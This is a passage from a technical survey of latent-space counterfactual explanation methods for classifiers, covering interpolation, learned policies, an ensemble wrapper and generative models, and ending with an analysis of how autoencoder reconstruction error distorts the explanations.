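‖x − D(z, u)‖² + λ₁ · L_lkd − λ₂ · L_adv

The last term involves an extra classifier, which is trained to predict ŷ from u by minimizing a cross-entropy loss L_adv. The second encoder is trained to increase L_adv, which removes class information from u. Training alternates between these two updates.

To explain an input, the method keeps u fixed and moves z in a straight line from its starting point to the centre μ₁ of the target class:

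z(α) = (1 − α) · z0 + α · μ₁, with α between 0 and 1

It decodes a fixed number of points on this line and looks for one where the classifier's score is 0.5, within a set tolerance. In the worked example with a one-number code, z0 was 2 and the boundary was at 1.5. If the centre of the target class were 0.5, the line would cross the boundary at α = 1/3. A search that tried α in steps of 0.1 and stopped at the first change of class would return z' = 1.4 after four predictions.

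Zhao and colleagues tested the method on turning ones into sevens in MNIST, on predicting incomes above $50,000 in the Adult census data, and on loan defaults at Lending Club. They compared it with a latent gradient search like Latent-CF, the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise, and the learned policy from *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning* (Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise, 2021).

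| Method | Digits: valid | Digits: seconds | Adult: valid | Adult: seconds | Loans: valid | Loans: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpolation | 89.5% | 0.007 | 90.3% | 0.008 | 92.1% | 0.007 |
| Latent gradient search | 77.9% | 1.568 | 84.2% | 1.568 | 76.3% | 3.569 |
| Prototype | 58.7% | 1.345 | 75.3% | 7.345 | 75.7% | 3.137 |
| Learned policy | 60.5% | 0.085 | 65.3% | 1.804 | 67.5% | 0.035 |

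Interpolation was the fastest method and produced valid counterfactuals most often on all three datasets, although the times exclude training the autoencoder. It still failed for about one input in ten, possibly because the published procedure accepts a score within the tolerance on either side of 0.5, so it can return a point just short of the boundary.

Interpolation also had the lowest reconstruction error when Zhao and colleagues passed the counterfactuals through an autoencoder, but this test tends to favour methods that generate their outputs with one. Their figures for the size of the changes are harder to use because a sum of absolute changes can never be smaller than the Euclidean distance, yet they report a sum of 0.014 and a distance of 1.075 for the prototype method on digits. They acknowledge that a straight line in latent space guarantees neither sparsity nor proximity in the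 input space. Their only evidence that their method preserves slant and stroke thickness is a set of example images of ones turning into sevens.

### Training a policy to propose the code

Every method so far starts a new search for each input. Samoilescu and colleagues instead train a network, the actor, to output the final code z' directly. The actor receives the starting code z0, the classifier's prediction for x, the desired class y' and a vector c that specifies which features may change and by how much.

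The actor cannot learn from the classifier's gradient, because the classifier may not have one. So a second network, the critic, learns to predict whether a proposed code will succeed. The critic is differentiable, so the actor can use its gradient to improve. This method comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Here the reward R is 1 if the decoded counterfactual gets the desired class and 0 otherwise.

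Writing s for the actor's four inputs and Q for the critic's prediction, the critic minimises the average of

(Q(s, z') − R)²

and the actor minimises the average of

−Q(s, z') + λₛ · d(x, x') + λ_c · ‖z' − E(x')‖²

The first term of the actor's loss rewards codes that the critic predicts will succeed. The distance d adds up absolute changes in numerical features and counts changed categories. The last term penalizes any difference between the counterfactual's original code and the code obtained by encoding it again, which discourages codes that decode to unusual inputs.

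Training repeats the following steps.

1. Draw a batch of training inputs and give each one a random target class and random constraints.
2. Encode the inputs, let the actor propose codes, and add a little noise so that it explores. For the first 100 steps, use entirely random codes instead.
3. Decode the codes, enforce the constraints and query the classifier for the reward.
4. Store the results in a memory of recent attempts.
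5. Draw a batch from this memory, update the critic, then update the actor.

After training, producing a counterfactual takes one pass through the encoder, the actor and the decoder. Because the method doesn't need the reward's gradient, it can round an age to a whole number or clip a value to its permitted range before querying the classifier. *ReLAX* (Chen, Silvestri and colleagues, 2021) also uses reinforcement learning, but its agent builds a counterfactual through a sequence of decisions.

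Samoilescu and colleagues tested their policy on five tabular datasets with five types of classifier, including random forests. Two baselines had validity close to or higher than the policy's. One returns the nearest training example of the target class. The other, a version of the DiCE method, changes randomly chosen features and changes more of them if the first attempts fail. The distances below are for numerical features, which the breast cancer data lack.

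| Dataset | Valid: policy | Valid: nearest example | Valid: random changes | Distance: policy | Distance: nearest example | Distance: random changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 98.6% | 91.0% | 99.9% | 0.19 | 0.39 | 1.76 |
| Breast cancer | 99.2% | 100% | 100% | – | – | – |
| Covertype (forests) | 86.8% | 100% | 92.7% | 0.32 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Portuguese bank | 98.3% | 100% | 100% | 0.15 | 0.31 | 1.39 |
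| Spambase (email) | 99.2% | 100% | 99.6% | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.28 |

The policy's advantage is therefore in smaller numerical changes rather than validity. Random changes altered fewer categories on all four datasets that have them.

The autoencoder improved validity, even though tables have few features to compress. With the same weight λₛ = 0.5, a policy that worked directly on the features produced valid counterfactuals 84.6% of the time on average, compared with 96.4% for one that worked on codes. The numerical distances were almost the same, at 0.20 and 0.21, but the policy with the autoencoder changed more categories.

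The published examples suggest that a policy can learn to make much the same change for almost everyone. In the first set of examples from Adult, the counterfactuals for all ten people whose prediction had to rise above $50,000 raised capital gain to between 5,796 and 9,586. Nothing else changed for nine of them, but the tenth, a 17-year-old, also had their age changed to 27. These counterfactuals are valid and sparse, and they show how much weight the classifier puts on capital gains, but they give people little guidance about their own circumstances.

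For images, Samoilescu and colleagues changed only the autoencoder and some settings. They used 32-number codes for MNIST and 128-number codes for photographs of faces, which a classifier sorted by age and whether the person was smiling. They showed examples for every target class but reported no scores. Zhao and colleagues measured a validity of 60.5% for ones and sevens, much lower than the policy's results on tables, and 65.3% on Adult, where Samoilescu and colleagues had reported 98.6%. The two groups used different features and classifiers, and the gap is large enough that anyone who trains a policy should measure its validity on their own classifier.

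### Comparing the approaches

| Method | Access to the classifier | Training beforehand | Predictions per explanation | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent gradient search | Gradients | Autoencoder | One per step | Depends on where the search stops |
| Growing spheres | Labels | None | Thousands per layer | Certain once the search ends |
| C-CHVAE | Labels | Autoencoder | Many per layer | Certain for any result, but there may be none |
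| Gaussian-mixture interpolation | Labels for the training data, then scores | Autoencoder for each classifier | One per point on the line | Not guaranteed |
| Learned policy | Labels | Autoencoder, then actor and critic for each classifier | Two, including a final check | Not guaranteed |

The sampling methods return only points that the classifier has already assigned to a different class. A policy generates a single candidate, which may not change the class. One extra classifier prediction shows whether it does, and if it doesn't, a system can fall back on sampling.

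C-CHVAE's autoencoder does not depend on the classifier, so it can be used with a new classifier without retraining. The Gaussian-mixture autoencoder learns its clusters from one classifier's labels, and a policy is trained on one classifier's rewards, so both need retraining when the classifier changes.

Training a policy takes fewer classifier predictions overall than searching for each explanation once the number of explanations exceeds the predictions used in training divided by those saved per explanation. Samoilescu and colleagues trained for 100,000 steps with batches of 128, which requires the classifier to label about 12.8 million candidates. Their policy needs about 1,280 explanations to use fewer predictions in total than a sampling search that makes 10,000 per input. It needs about 130,000 to use fewer than an interpolation that tries 100 points, not counting the single pass over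 the training data that interpolation needs for its labels.

The calculation can also use time. On Zhao and colleagues' digits, the policy saved about 1.5 seconds per explanation compared with the latent gradient search, so it takes about 2,400 explanations to make up for each hour of training. Li, Hosseinzadeh and colleagues (2026) observed the same pattern with a similar policy in *Scalable Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series via Policy Learning*. Their policy was slower overall than individual searches on small test sets but fastest on the largest ones. A bank that explains every refusal for a year could easily make up the training time, whereas an auditor with fifty cases would do better to run a separate search for each.

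## How an encoder and decoder let one explainer handle any data type

Latent searches work on vectors of numbers, so they run the same way whether the result decodes to a loan application or a heartbeat. In *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers* (2021), Guidotti and Ruggieri use this to apply an explainer for numeric tables to images and time series, by putting an encoder in front of it and a decoder behind it. They call the combination data-agnostic, meaning that the explainer's definition does not depend on the type of data.

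### The wrapper

An explainer for tables needs a row x, the classifier f, a set X of known examples and a set A of features that it may change. If explain(x, f, X, A) stands for the counterfactuals it returns, the wrapped version is

D( explain( E(x), f(D(·)), E(X), A' ) )

The explainer receives the code of the input and the codes of the known examples. It queries the combined function f(D(·)) instead of the classifier. The set A' lists the numbers in the code that the explainer may change. A code is formatted like a table row with unnamed numeric columns, so the explainer needs no modification. If it needed only the classifier's outputs before, it still does.

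An autoencoder might compress a 28-by-28-pixel image of a handwritten 4 into a row of 16 numbers. Its encoder converts the training images into a table of such rows, one per image. The explainer edits the 4's row, for example by replacing the value in column 7. To classify each edited row, the wrapper decodes it into an image and passes the image to the classifier. When the classifier labels an image a 9, the explainer returns that image's row, and the decoder turns it into the counterfactual.

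A time series goes through the same steps. As a simple example, suppose a series has four readings, x = (1, 3, 6, 8), the encoder averages each pair of readings, and the decoder repeats each average twice. The classifier labels a series abnormal if the last reading exceeds the first by more than 4. The explainer tries several values in each column of the code until it finds one that changes the class, then repeatedly halves the gap between a value that changes the class and one that does not.

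| Stage | Code | Series | Last minus first | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | – | (1, 3, 6, 8) | 7 | Abnormal |
| Encode and decode | (2, 7) | (2, 2, 7, 7) | 5 | Abnormal |
| First value that works | (2, 5.5) | (2, 2, 5.5, 5.5) | 3.5 | Normal |
| Halfway back to 7 | (2, 6.25) | (2, 2, 6.25, 6.25) | 4.25 | Abnormal |
| Halfway back to 5.5 | (2, 5.875) | (2, 2, 5.875, 5.875) | 3.875 | Normal |

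The explainer changed only one of the two numbers in the code, but all four readings in the counterfactual differ from the input. The first two differ only because the encoder averaged them.

The wrapped explainer also starts from the class of the reconstruction, f(D(E(x))), which may not be the class of the input. With a threshold of 6 instead of 4, the input would be abnormal and its reconstruction normal. The explainer would then look for a change that makes the series abnormal, the opposite of what the user wants. Comparing the two classes detects this problem before the search starts.

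### The members of the ensemble

The wrapper works with any explainer for numeric data. Guidotti and Ruggieri use it with an ensemble modelled on random forests. The ensemble runs ten simple explainers, picked at random from three types. Each explainer gets a random sample of the known examples and may change only a random subset of the features. The ensemble then pools their counterfactuals and selects at most k of them.

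The brute-force type divides each feature's range, taken from the known examples that the classifier assigns to other classes, into ten equal intervals. It tries the middle of each interval as a new value, starting with the variations closest to x, and refines any that work by halving, as in the example above. Guidotti and Ruggieri set the maximum number of features it may change at once to one. That gives at most 160 variations for a 16-number code, compared with 7,840 for the pixels of an MNIST image. The difference grows quickly when more features can change at once, since 16 numbers form 120 pairs and 784 pixels form 306,936.

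The tree-based type trains a decision tree to imitate the classifier on the known examples. Each path through the tree is a list of conditions, such as "column 3 is above 0.2", that ends in a predicted class. The explainer tries the paths that end in a different class from x's, starting with those whose conditions x comes closest to meeting. For each path, it takes the nearest known example that meets the conditions, resets any features it isn't allowed to change to their values in x, and checks the result with the classifier.

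Because each explainer may change only some of the numbers in the code, this restoring step produces a code that combines part of a real example's code with part of z0. The two parts may never occur together in real data, so the decoder may produce a poor image from the combination even though each part came from a good one.

The remaining type is a version of growing spheres that starts with a large radius and shrinks it until it has bracketed the decision boundary. It samples points using a method that other researchers developed for the latent spaces of generative models, then returns the valid points closest to x.

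### Choosing among the candidates

From the pool of candidates, the ensemble looks for the selection S of at most k counterfactuals that maximises

(number of candidates that S covers) − λ · Σ d(c, x)

where the sum runs over the counterfactuals c in S. A selected counterfactual covers the h candidates most similar to it, including itself. The first term therefore rewards a varied selection, while the second penalises distance from the input.

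Suppose the pool holds six candidates in two tight groups of three, one group at distance 1 from x and the other at distance 2. Let h = 3, so that any candidate covers its whole group, and let k = 2. A single near candidate scores 3 − λ. Two near candidates score 3 − 2λ, because they cover the same three candidates. A pair with one from each group scores 6 − 3λ. The best selection is one from each group if λ is below 1.5 and a single near candidate if λ is between 1.5 and 3. If λ is above 3, every selection scores less than zero, so it is best to return nothing.

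The ensemble uses a greedy algorithm to approximate the best selection, since checking every subset would take too long. The weight λ depends on the data, because the number of covered candidates has no units but distances change with the number and scale of the coordinates. A value that gives several alternatives for a 12-column table might give only one for an image.

### Experiments on nine datasets

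Guidotti and Ruggieri tested the ensemble on four tables, two sets of images and three sets of time series.

| Type | Datasets | Size of one input | Classifiers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables | Adult, COMPAS, FICO, German credit | 10 to 23 features | Random forest and neural network | 56% to 85% |
| Images | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | 28 × 28 pixels | Convolutional network | 97% and 99% |
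| Time series | GunPoint, power demand, ECG200 | 24 to 150 readings | Convolutional network | 72% to 98% |

They explained 100 test inputs from each dataset. The ensemble searched the tables directly, so only the image and time-series experiments tested the wrapper. Those experiments used only neural-network classifiers, so they never combined the wrapper with a classifier that has no gradient, although the construction allows it. The time-series data were also limited, since ECG200 contains only 200 heartbeats and the 100 they explained left at most 100 for training the classifier and the autoencoder.

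The competitors were the methods of Wachter and colleagues, Dhurandhar and colleagues, and Van Looveren and Klaise, along with four others. These were DiCE, which uses gradients to find several different counterfactuals together, the brute-force search in a library called FAT, an optimisation toolbox called CEML, and a case-based method that builds on known examples. All ran with default or recommended settings. Guidotti and Ruggieri scored the results with a median-scaled distance that differs substantially from the one inside their ensemble, which removes one possible advantage for the ensemble. The table below lists their measures and the ensemble's results on tabular data.

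| Measure | Definition | Result for the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Share of the k requested counterfactuals that the method returns | At least 80%, as for DiCE, brute force and the case-based method |
| Actionability | Share of the k requested that leave fixed features alone | One of three methods with a notable share, with brute force and the case-based method |
| Implausibility | Average distance to the nearest known example | Lower than DiCE and brute force, similar to the case-based method |
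| Dissimilarity | Distance from the input, and share of features changed | Further away than brute force, but with about as many changes |
| Diversity | Distance between counterfactuals, and share of features that differ | Further apart than brute force, with about as many differences |
| Discriminative power | Accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier that has only x and its counterfactuals as examples | Slightly below DiCE, brute force, CEML and the case-based method |
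| Instability | Difference from the counterfactuals of the most similar input of the same class | Slightly worse than brute force, slightly better than DiCE |
| Runtime | Time per explanation | Under a minute on average, which only brute force also achieved |

Guidotti and Ruggieri expected that combining several explainers would make the results more stable, as combining classifiers does, but a single brute-force search was slightly more stable than the ensemble. The ensemble seldom came first on any one measure, but it came first overall because it did reasonably well on nearly all of them. Guidotti and Ruggieri ranked the methods in every run, where a run is one combination of dataset, classifier, measure and k, and averaged the ranks. The ensemble had the best average rank on tabular data by a statistically significant margin, and its variants had the best average ranks on images and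 time series.

The significance test is generous. It is a Nemenyi test, which treats two methods as different if their average ranks differ by more than

q · √( m(m + 1) / (6N) )

where m is the number of methods, N is the number of runs and q is a constant, about 3.03 for eight methods. The four tables and two classifiers form eight combinations. If each counted as one run, the average ranks would have to differ by 3.7 places. Counting ten measures separately gives 80 runs and lowers this to 1.2 places, and counting several values of k lowers it further. But these runs are not independent, since all ten scores describe the same counterfactuals.

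The measures also favour methods that return several counterfactuals. CEML and the methods of Wachter and colleagues, Dhurandhar and colleagues, and Van Looveren and Klaise return only one. With k = 10, a single counterfactual can score at most 0.1 for size and actionability and always scores zero on both diversity measures. A user who wants alternatives may reasonably prefer the ensemble, but the ranking does not mean that its individual counterfactuals are better.

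The paper's abstract describes the ensemble as covering all the desirable properties. *Counterfactual explanations and how to find them* (Guidotti, 2022), a survey and benchmark, concluded that no existing explainer could guarantee all of these properties at once. In that benchmark, methods that select examples from a dataset, or build counterfactuals only from real feature values, typically gave the best trade-offs.

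### How much the autoencoder contributed

On images and time series, Guidotti and Ruggieri also ran the ensemble with simpler encoders. One was the identity, E(x) = x, which makes every pixel or reading a column. Others used 7 by 7 or 4 by 4 kernels, which presumably summarise each block of pixels in one number, like the pairwise averages in the earlier example. These would reduce an MNIST image to 16 or 49 numbers without any training.

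The simpler versions were also among the best-ranked methods. The identity version has the same members and selection rule as the full method but no autoencoder, so its advantage over the competitors must come from the ensemble. Only comparing these two versions could show what the autoencoder adds, and the published comparison does not isolate any gain in quality. The autoencoder did increase the runtime, because the decoder has to process every candidate before the classifier can, while the identity and 4-by-4 versions were among the fastest methods on images.

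The measures could also have missed a real benefit. The method of Wachter and colleagues, which edits pixels directly, produced the images with the lowest implausibility, measured as the distance to the nearest known example of any class. An image of a 4 with faint speckle that makes the classifier label it a 9 is still very close to other images of fours, so it scores well. A search that redraws the digit as a proper 9 may score worse. None of the paper's three figures shows a decoded image or series, so readers cannot judge the results by eye.

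Latent-CF is stronger evidence that an autoencoder helps with images, because the same gradient descent changed far fewer pixels when it searched the autoencoder's codes instead of the pixels directly. An equivalent test of the wrapper would run the same ensemble with each encoder and measure whether the results resemble the new class, for instance with Van Looveren and Klaise's ratio of reconstruction errors.

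### Keeping features fixed

A more definite drawback of the wrapper is that it makes actionability constraints hard to apply. In a table, an explainer can keep age fixed by never editing the age column. Guidotti and Ruggieri fixed seven of the twelve features in Adult this way, including age, race and sex. A code has no separate column for each input feature, and one number in it may affect hundreds of pixels or every reading in a time series. They found no easy way to translate a restriction on the input into one on the code, so they let the explainers change any number in the code and gave up actionability constraints for images and time series. A doctor could not, for example, ask for a counterfactual heartbeat that differs only in its second half.

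The translation is easier if the encoder is linear, because each number in the code is a weighted sum of features and the weights show which features it depends on. Bodria and colleagues used a linear encoding to build an interpretable latent space and tested it on tables and images. However, a linear encoder is less flexible because it cannot follow a curved data manifold.

Another option is to check the restriction after decoding and adjust the code until it holds. Jiang, Leofante and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesising Counterfactual Explanations via Label-Conditional Gaussian Mixture Variational Autoencoders*, do this in a method called LAPACE. Like the Gaussian-mixture method of Zhao and colleagues, it moves from z0 in a straight line towards the centre of a cluster, but each class has several clusters, so the user gets several paths. The user writes a restriction as a function r that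 is zero or negative when the decoded input satisfies it. At each point on the path where the restriction fails, the method repeats

z ← z − η · ∇r(D(z))

until the restriction holds or a limit on the number of corrections is reached. The gradient passes through the decoder but not the classifier, so the classifier can remain a black box.

In Jiang and colleagues' example, the method turned a 5 into a 7 with a dash through its stem. To remove the dash, they penalised any value above 0.01 in a block of 42 pixels, and the corrected path led to a 7 with a much fainter dash. This is a single illustration, and their measurements come from tables, where the method found a valid counterfactual that met all the chosen restrictions for every test input. Overwriting the decoded values did equally well, so these tests do not show that correcting the code is better. Overwriting is less suitable for images,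 though, where it could leave a visible patch.

A latent space with named coordinates avoids the problem. *FlowCF* (Panagiotou and Ntoutsi, 2026) used an image encoder that describes a photograph of a face with six numbers, for bangs, glasses, hair, youth, maleness and smile. It ran seven explainers designed for tables on these numbers and decoded the results into faces, which a separate classifier then classified. Someone who wants to keep the hair unchanged can hold the hair number constant, although the decoder may still alter the hair slightly when another number changes.

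Panagiotou and Ntoutsi showed results for two faces, and all seven methods changed the classifier's decision for both. Their own method learns a change that moves an input towards the target class, together with a gate that switches off the unneeded parts of that change. It changed only the number for the attribute that the classifier was predicting. When the target was "male", TABCF also turned blonde hair black, and REVISE and C-CHVAE made the person look older. When the target was "young", several methods made the face more feminine. Panagiotou and Ntoutsi attribute these side effects to correlations in the photographs, where few men have blonde hair and women tend to be younger.

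Two faces are enough to show that table explainers can run on image codes, but too few to rank the explainers. The explanations are also limited to six attributes, such as hair and glasses. If a classifier relied on the photograph's background, an explainer that can change only those attributes might never reveal it.

### The parts that each data type needs

Even with the wrapper, someone has to train a new autoencoder for each dataset and choose a distance. Guidotti and Ruggieri used Euclidean distance for images and time series, but combined it with category mismatches for tables. Samoilescu and colleagues describe their learned policy as adaptable to other types of data by "changing only the autoencoder component", but that change can take substantial work. All the pixels in an image are the same kind of quantity, so one output layer can produce them. A table may contain ages, incomes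 and occupations, so the decoder Samoilescu and colleagues use needs a separate output for each feature.

Their design seems to transfer. Li and colleagues tested a similar policy on 13 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time series.

Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, share much less between data types. They train a generator that takes an input and a desired class y' and produces a counterfactual in one pass. The loss always has the form

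w · (class loss) + v · d(x, x') + (realism loss)

The class loss compares f(x') with y', and the realism loss penalises counterfactuals that do not look like real data. Everything else depends on the data type. Most of the generators are part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network learns to distinguish generated data from real data while the generator learns to produce data that the second network classifies as real.

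| | Faces | Heartbeats | Census records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | CelebA, over 200,000 photographs | 5,000 heartbeats from one patient | Adult, 32,561 people |
| Network design | BigGAN, for images | RCGAN, for sequences | CTGAN, for tables |
| Generator's output | The whole counterfactual | A change to add to the input | The whole counterfactual |
| Must map x' back to x | Yes | Yes | No |
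| Class weight w and distance weight v | 0.5 and 2 | 1 and 2 | 1 and 10 |

Van Looveren and colleagues compared their generator with another generative method, the Born Identity Network, on images of faces. Their method had a Fréchet Inception Distance of 5.76, compared with 96.56 for the Born Identity Network (lower is better). The Born Identity Network tended to add a similar smile to every face, regardless of its expression or pose.

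For heartbeats and census records, they measured how much the counterfactuals as a group differed from real data using maximum mean discrepancy, which is close to zero when two groups of data have the same distribution. On heartbeats, the prototype method scored 0.027 and their own scored 0.035, so the prototype method's counterfactuals looked slightly more realistic. But when they compared the counterfactuals only with real heartbeats of the same predicted class, the prototype method scored 0.22 and 0.21 for the two classes, and theirs scored 0.096 and 0.15. The prototype method had mostly left the heartbeats looking like their original class. Guidotti and Ruggieri's implausibility measure also ignores class, so it could miss the same failure.

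On census records, the generator scored 0.021, compared with 0.047 for DiCE and 0.059 for the prototype method. It made the smallest numerical changes, but changed an average of 2.1 categories per person, while DiCE changed 0.4. Some of the results are impractical. In the published examples, all ten people whose predicted income had to rise became older and married, and one changed from a 21-year-old with a high-school education to a 59-year-old with a doctorate. None of the results tables shows how often the counterfactuals received the desired class.

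These generators also need a differentiable classifier, as Samoilescu and colleagues point out, because training passes the classifier's gradient back to the generator. The wrapper works with any classifier but depends on the quality of its autoencoder. For heartbeats, Van Looveren and colleagues also describe a generator that uses an autoencoder differently:

x' = x + D(E(x), f(x), y')

Here the decoder produces a change to the input instead of a complete series, so it can leave some readings exactly as they were.

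### Other meanings of "agnostic"

*RealAC* (Arefeen, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh, 2026) describes its method as domain-agnostic because it learns from the data how features depend on one another, without expert knowledge or a causal diagram. The same method can therefore handle tables about diabetes and about incomes. This is different from being data-agnostic in Guidotti and Ruggieri's sense, which the method is not, since all five of its datasets are tables. It is also not model-agnostic, because the classifier has to be a differentiable neural network.

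*TimeSAE* (2026) describes the components of its time series explainer as "domain-agnostic". The explainer also outperformed two others on four tabular datasets. On Adult, for example, it scored 0.70 for identifying important features, compared with 0.62 for the better of the other two. But it does not search for counterfactuals, so this result is weak evidence about whether a latent search would transfer as well.

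An explainer can also cover several data types without an autoencoder. CFNOW, one of the baselines Arefeen and colleagues used, is a search method for tables, images and text that de Oliveira, Sörensen and Martens published in 2023 and call data-independent. It searches for small changes to the input itself, which avoids decoder errors, but it has no learned model of the data to keep those changes realistic.

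## What is lost when a counterfactual is decoded

A person given a counterfactual compares it with their input x and reads the differences as the explanation. But a latent search starts from the reconstruction D(z0) rather than x, so the differences also include any changes the autoencoder made when reconstructing x. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) notes that counterfactuals from pretrained decoders can diverge from the input image and become harder to interpret.

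### Splitting the reported change

Subtracting and adding D(z0) splits the difference between the counterfactual and the input into two parts:

D(z') − x = (D(z') − D(z0)) + (D(z0) − x)

The difference D(z') − x is the sum of D(z') − D(z0), the change made by the search, and D(z0) − x, the reconstruction error. This identity holds for every autoencoder and search method, as long as the inputs are numeric.

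In the earlier worked example, the input x = (2, 1) had the code z0 = 2, which decodes to (1.2, 1.6). The search ended at z' = 1.5, which decodes to (0.9, 1.2).

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Search's change | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Reconstruction error | −0.8 | +0.6 |
| Reported change | −1.1 | +0.2 |

A reader who compares the input (2, 1) with the counterfactual (0.9, 1.2) would conclude that the second feature has to rise slightly, but the search lowered it. Most of the distance between the two points also comes from the reconstruction error, whose squared length is 1, compared with 0.25 for the search's change. These sum to the total squared distance of 1.25 only because the error is perpendicular to the line of decoded points. In other cases, the two changes can cancel. If an autoencoder raises a feature by 5 and the search lowers it by 5, the counterfactual shows no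 change in that feature.

Balasubramanian and colleagues published example loans with the original x and the decoded counterfactual D(z'), but without the reconstruction D(z0), so readers cannot tell how much of each change comes from reconstruction error. For one borrower, the interest rate fell from 18.0% to 15.5% and the debt-to-income ratio from 24.9 to 11.8. Both changes look sensible, but some of the improvement may be reconstruction error.

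### Reconstructions that change the class

Suppose a different classifier computes the score x₁ − x₂ and assigns class A if the score is positive and class B if it is negative. The input (2, 1) has a score of 1, so it belongs to class A. Its reconstruction (1.2, 1.6) has a score of −0.4, so the autoencoder has already changed the class to B before the search begins.

*Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) describes a loop that encodes the image, then follows the gradient until the classifier's output on D(z) passes the target. If the output on the initial reconstruction, D(z0), has already passed the target, this stopping rule ends the loop at once and returns D(z0). The result is a valid counterfactual, but the entire reported change is reconstruction error.

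With a target probability of 0.5, Latent-CF would move from z = 2 towards the boundary at z = 0 and return a point near (0, 0), because every decoded point has the score −0.2z. The search would raise the probability of class A along the way, even though the input was already in class A.

### Sources of reconstruction error

The most obvious source of loss is the bottleneck. In the worked example, a single number records the position along the line but not the distance from it. A wider bottleneck keeps more, but it can make the search less useful. Cohen, Brooks and colleagues (2021), in *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift*, varied the bottleneck size of an autoencoder for chest X-rays while explaining a classifier's predictions of an enlarged heart. Reconstructions from a very small code lost details such as the ribs, but with a large code the search made spotty changes that did not clearly alter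 the size of the heart. They settled on a code of 4,608 numbers.

They also noticed that, late in training, the explanations overlapped less with the areas experts had marked, even though the reconstruction error was still falling. *Hierarchical Variational Autoencoder for Visual Counterfactuals* (2021) offers a possible reason. It found that training for pixel accuracy confined some codes to tiny regions with an almost fixed output, so editing them had little effect on the image.

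A VAE loses information even when its code has enough numbers, because its loss charges for every deviation from the prior. A linear model with one feature shows how much. Let δ be the feature's deviation from its average and s² its variance. The encoder outputs a mean aδ and a standard deviation σ, and the decoder multiplies the code by w. The average of the VAE loss given earlier is then

c · ((1 − wa)²s² + w²σ²) + ½ · (a²s² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

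Setting the derivatives to zero gives

wa = 1 − 1/(2cs²)

provided that 2cs² is greater than 1. The product wa is the share of each deviation that survives decoding. With c = 1, a feature with a variance of 5 keeps 90% of its deviation, and one with a variance of 0.6 keeps only 17%. At a variance of 0.5 or less, the best solution ignores the feature and always outputs its average. A classifier may still rely on that feature.

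Training with squared error also blurs fine detail. Suppose two equally common images share a code and differ only in whether a thin white stroke falls on one pixel or the pixel beside it. If white is 1 and black is 0, a decoder that outputs grey (0.5) for both pixels always has a squared error of 0.5. A decoder that always puts the stroke on the same pixel has an error of 0 half the time and 2 the other half, which averages to 1. Training therefore favours the grey smudge, although neither image contains one. Goldwasser and Hooker countered this on MNIST by adding penalties to the VAE loss that encourage sparse images and smooth edges.

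Rare inputs are reconstructed less accurately because training minimises an average loss, and a detail that appears in one image in a thousand contributes very little to it. Dombrowski, Gerken and colleagues show this in *Diffeomorphic Counterfactuals with Generative Models* (2024), using photographs of faces and the generator of a GAN. In one photograph, the generator did not properly reproduce the person's arm, which is rarely visible in that dataset. It also altered a highly structured background, and the counterfactuals changed the backgrounds even more.

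Some of the error comes from the encoder rather than the decoder. *ResetEdit* (2026), a method for editing generated images, notes that a VAE's encoder is not an exact inverse of its decoder, and refines the encoder's code by optimisation. A counterfactual search could likewise replace E(x) as its starting point with the code that minimises ‖x − D(z)‖², though this requires an extra optimisation for each input. It helps only if the decoder can produce something closer to x than D(E(x)). In the worked example it cannot, because (1.2, 1.6) is already the closest point on the line.

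### Small errors and changed predictions

A low reconstruction error does not guarantee that the prediction stays the same. For a linear score w · x, where w now stands for the classifier's weights, the reconstruction moves the score by

w · (D(z0) − x)

The direction of the error matters as much as its size. In the worked example, the same error moves x₁ + x₂ by −0.2 and x₁ − x₂ by −1.4.

High-dimensional inputs make the effect more extreme. Suppose a score is the sum of 784 pixels, each weighted by 0.5 or −0.5, and the autoencoder changes every pixel by 0.01. The mean squared error is only 0.0001. If the signs of the errors are random, the score typically moves by about 0.14. If every error has the opposite sign to its pixel's weight, the score falls by 3.9, which is enough to lower a probability from 0.88 to 0.13. Real errors are not random, because blur weakens fine detail throughout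 an image. If a classifier relies on fine detail, many of these errors are likely to push its score the same way.

Cohen and colleagues measured the effect on three chest X-ray classifiers. For each condition, they ran the classifiers on 500 positive images, which are labeled as showing the condition, and 500 negative images. They then passed the images through the autoencoder without any search and ran the classifiers again. The table shows the average outputs for an enlarged heart and for effusion, which is fluid around the lungs.

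| Classifier | Condition | Positive: original | Positive: decoded | Negative: original | Negative: decoded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRV-all | Enlarged heart | 0.53 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| XRV-mimic | Enlarged heart | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| JF Healthcare | Enlarged heart | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| XRV-all | Effusion | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| XRV-mimic | Effusion | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
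| JF Healthcare | Effusion | 0.54 | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

Across all the conditions Cohen and colleagues tested, reconstruction lowered the classifiers' average output by 0.12 on positive images and by 0.04 on negative ones. They think the autoencoder removes some of the features that cause high predictions. The effect depends on the classifier, even with the same autoencoder. For an enlarged heart, reconstruction shrank the gap between JF Healthcare's average outputs on positive and negative images from 0.41 to 0.14, but it barely changed the gap for XRV-mimic.

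JF Healthcare's average for effusion fell from just above 0.5, the threshold for a positive prediction, to well below it. Many images probably changed class, but averages cannot show how many. A large drop may leave an image on the same side of the threshold, and changes in opposite directions cancel out. Anyone with a trained autoencoder can count the changes by comparing the classes of x and D(E(x)) over a test set, which takes two predictions per input and no search.

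### Comparing the counterfactual with the reconstruction

The easiest repair is to show the user D(z0) beside D(z'), so that every visible difference comes from the search. Cohen and colleagues do this in their method, Latent Shift. It computes the gradient once, at the starting code, and decodes a series of codes along it:

z(λ) = z0 + λ · ∇f(D(z0))

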